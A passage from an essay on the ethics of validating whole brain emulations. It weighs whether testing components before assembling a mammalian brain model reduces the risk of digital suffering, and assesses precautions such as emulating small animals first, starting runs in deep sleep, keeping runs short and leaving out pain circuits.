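| Nobody can test a part outside a whole brain | Nothing | Small whole animals first; a sleeping or short first run; leaving out pain |
| Testers can check parts only incompletely | Remove some errors before the first whole brain runs | All of these, and joining a few regions at a time |
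| Only the last stage of testing needs a whole brain | Remove most errors inside the parts, leaving mainly faults in how they interact | All of these, with the component-first order almost unchanged |

The claim in the top row is false in general, though if it were true, working on components first would be pointless. Modellers have predicted the output of isolated retinas, and earlier measurements of Kenyon cells revealed a fault in a model of a fly's entire nervous system. A defender could restrict the claim to association cortex, where nobody can control the input or say what the output should be. Even there, a model that mispredicts how ion channels behave in a dish needs repair before it is used in a brain emulation.

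The evidence from cortex best fits the middle row, because tests on slices can expose errors but leave many conditions untested. The bottom row seems right for a few parts, such as the retina, where results from isolated tissue need only moderate correction to apply in an awake animal.

If the claim in the top row is true, nobody can validate a mammalian emulation without first creating brains of unknown quality. Even that would not make it acceptable to integrate a mammal's brain early. Someone who gives enough weight to the possible suffering could conclude that nobody should build a mammalian emulation. Chomanski notes that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger favours banning research on artificial consciousness, while John Basl favours more modest ways of reducing the harm.

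### Small animals and partly joined brains

One compromise is to emulate whole small animals before working on parts of large brains. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, and thought it would serve as a test bed. Modellers could then move from insects to larger brains in many steps, and stop at any step if the results looked bad. By the estimates Sandberg and Bostrom cite, a mouse has about 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, a cat 3 percent and a macaque 14 percent.

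The welfare gain depends on small animals having less capacity to suffer, which is likely but uncertain. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) suggests that an accurate insect emulation may well have some form of consciousness, and recommends using insects to work out ethical rules before anyone emulates a human. The paper appeals to integrated information theory. This is an odd choice because the theory's leading proponents argue that a simulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, however accurate it was. Theories that hold that the right organisation is enough for consciousness would support the concern better.

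*The Mousing Problem* (2026) argues that Eon Systems' simulated fly already makes digital suffering a question for measurement rather than philosophy, since the company has named mice and humans as its next targets. This overstates what we can learn from the fly, because the brain model controls so little of its behaviour. But the warning is timely, since rules would be more useful before the first mouse is simulated than afterward.

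The number of emulations also matters. If an hour of a fly's suffering counts for a thousandth as much as an hour of a mouse's, then running 1,000 distressed fly emulations is as bad as running one distressed mouse emulation for the same time. A laboratory could easily run that many, since software can be copied.

Validating emulations on whole small animals avoids losing inputs or modulators when tissue is cut, but the results may not transfer to other species. Experiments on flies can show that electrical synapses matter, which mouse modellers should take into account, but they can't test a model of the cortex because flies don't have one.

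Another compromise is to join a few regions of a mammal's brain at a time. For a mouse planning a lick, modellers could join the frontal area to the connected thalamus and test the pair before adding more. The pair contains the loop that maintains the plan, so the test can show something neither region could show alone. The modellers still have to supply substitutes for the remaining inputs, and errors in those substitutes become harder to separate from errors in the pair.

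The welfare gain from partial joining is clear for two small regions and becomes less clear with each region added. Sandberg's principle is little help here, because no animal has a brain made up of only a frontal area and part of the thalamus. Loops between the thalamus and the cortex are central to some theories of consciousness. If those theories are right, the loops that modellers most need for an informative test may also matter most for experience, so a cautious modeller would keep the first joined regions small.

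### Starting the brain in deep sleep

The roadmap gives slow-wave sleep as an example of the activity that a functional brain emulation, its third success criterion, could produce. Modellers could therefore give the first integrated mammal brain emulation the neuromodulator levels of deep sleep and stop it before it wakes. People woken from deep sleep are less likely to report an experience than people woken from dreaming sleep, though some still do. By analogy, a sleeping emulation would probably pose less risk to welfare than a waking one.

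Sleep also simplifies the test in one respect. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which Sandberg argued that life in a virtual environment might be too boring for an emulation. The article adds that an emulated brain could not work properly without a body and an environment. A sleeping brain needs much less of both, so modellers could look for gross faults before they had a good virtual body.

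However, even an isolated gyrus can produce slow waves, so a brain model could pass a slow-wave test with badly wrong connections between regions. The modellers could run more demanding tests during simulated sleep, checking whether spindles from the thalamus arrive at the right point in each slow wave, or whether a simulated sound spreads through the cortex as far as it does in a sleeping animal. But a circuit that works correctly only during sleep would pass all of these tests.

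The safeguard also depends on the model reproducing sleep accurately. If its response to neuromodulators is wrong, the levels that keep a real mouse asleep might leave the emulation partly awake. An automatic stop could end the run when activity began to look like waking, but its designers would have to know what waking looks like in a faulty emulation, which may differ from waking in a healthy mouse.

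### Keeping runs short

A run of a few seconds limits how long anything can suffer. It would also fit expert timelines for human emulation, which generally refer to simulating the brain for a few seconds, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*

Short runs can still add up, since a thousand runs of ten seconds each come to almost three hours. Computing costs would do little to discourage them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so ten seconds would cost roughly $55 to $220. It also estimates that emulations would run at up to about five times real time, so ten seconds on the laboratory's clock could be 50 seconds for the emulation. A limit on run length should therefore count simulated time and cover the total over all runs.

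Short runs are good for checking fast responses. When Isbister and colleagues simulated a whisker flick, the important events were over within a fraction of a second. But Linssen and Koene point out that some brain processes take less than a millisecond, while learning can take days or years. The crab's stomach rhythm took up to half an hour to slow down after it lost its modulators, and a ten-second test would miss an error that develops that slowly.

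The beginning of a run may also be its least reliable part. A scan of a dead brain shows its structure but not each neuron's voltage at a particular moment, so modellers would have to estimate a starting state and let the activity settle. If settling takes five seconds, half of a ten-second run is useless as a test, though the emulation might still have experiences during that time.

A successful short run can even be misleading. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a model that behaves just like a human for about 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because its builders filled gaps in their knowledge with learning rules that no human brain uses. A longer run would expose the problem, but the limit on run length prevents one.

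### Leaving out pain

Sandberg has suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers. He told Ars Technica that these might work much better than real ones because modellers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

There are two ways to do this, and they affect validation very differently. In the first, the modellers could leave the brain intact and never send it a painful signal from the body. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would make this easy, since it treats pain as something the simulated body produces when a force or temperature is too high. It also suggests that pain from inflammation may be an unnecessary detail. The only loss is that the tests would not show how the emulation responds to injury, which seems minor for most purposes.

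But this protects the emulation only from pain that starts in the body. People with damaged nerves can feel pain without any injury to cause it, and a brain with faulty connections might too. An animal can also be frightened, exhausted or distressed without being in pain.

The more drastic option is to remove the circuits for pain and negative emotion from the brain itself. This might prevent more suffering, but it changes the system being tested. The circuits involved in fear and distress also affect attention, learning and sleep, partly by controlling the release of neuromodulators. Without them, other regions would receive the wrong inputs. If the reduced brain then behaved strangely, the modellers could not tell whether the cause was a modelling mistake or the missing circuits.

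The modellers could make the comparison fair by silencing the matching circuits in living mice, just as someone modelling a slice makes the same cuts in the model. They could then compare the mice's brain activity with the emulation's. A match would be evidence about the reduced brain, and the modellers would still have to restore the missing circuits to emulate a normal mouse. This approach would also require more animal experiments, which have to be weighed against the suffering that the method prevents.

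### Why all this might not be enough for a mammal

A critic could accept that each of these precautions lowers the risk and still argue that together they fail. The precautions work by avoiding the conditions in which a mammal is most likely to suffer, when it is awake, with its brain regions connected and its emotions working, for long enough that something can go badly for it. But an emulation of a normal mouse has to be accurate in those same conditions. However carefully the modellers proceed, the complete brain will have to run awake for a first time, and no earlier run will have tested it in that state.

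Results from elsewhere fill the gap less well for mammals than for flies, because learning shapes more of what a mammal's cortex does. A mammal's brain regions also exchange signals through so many axons that a partly joined brain always needs a large substitute for the parts not yet joined. Small errors may also combine. Linssen and Koene compare the details of an emulation to the hundreds of genetic variants associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect, and warn that choices with individually subtle effects could interact strongly.

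This is a good argument against promising that the first waking mammal will be safe. It is a weaker argument against working on components first, which can be worthwhile without that promise. In the earlier example, testing the parts reduced the number of failed whole brains from 100 to 20. The critic has shown that some failures will probably remain, but would need a further argument to show that the number would be close to 100.

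Experimenters can also test models of single parts against the same parts in awake animals, so the first waking run of an emulation need not be the first test of every part under waking conditions. This testing is slow and harms real animals. As Sandberg noted in his talk, researchers need accurate simulations before they can replace animal experiments, and developing those simulations will probably require such experiments.

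### When better parts make a worse first brain

Testing parts first could backfire if the tests are poor. For example, if modellers base their synapses on measurements from brain slices in a calcium-rich bath, every part could pass its test and the assembled cortex could still fire in synchronized bursts. The modellers may also trust the parts because they passed, and run the first whole brain for longer or with fewer safeguards than they would a rough prototype.

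In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Metzinger objects to conscious machines on the grounds that the first ones would have all kinds of deficits and would experience them, with nobody to represent the machines on an ethics committee. Linssen and Koene add that a long simulation at too low a fidelity could damage an emulation, and they suggest that whoever runs the simulation could then be liable.

Not every malfunction would involve suffering. A very crude brain model is likely to fall silent or go into something like a seizure, which Sandberg considers some evidence that it has no experiences. A very accurate one might be about as well off as the animal it copies. The risk of suffering may be greatest in between, where a model is good enough to have experiences but faulty enough for them to be bad. Nobody knows whether the risk follows this pattern or where it would peak.

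If it does, improving the parts before joining them could make the first whole brain conscious and distressed, when it would otherwise have been harmlessly broken. But modellers who start with a crude whole and keep improving it would pass through the dangerous range with a complete brain at every step.

A safer plan would combine the two approaches. Modellers could join very crude parts early to learn roughly what signals each part receives, then stop running the whole model. They would improve the parts separately, testing them against living tissue and awake animals, and rejoin them only when further tests revealed no more errors. The next whole-brain model would start in deep sleep and run briefly, with no painful input. The hardest decision would be when to stop running the crude version, because the modellers would have to decide without knowing how good a model must be before it can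 suffer.
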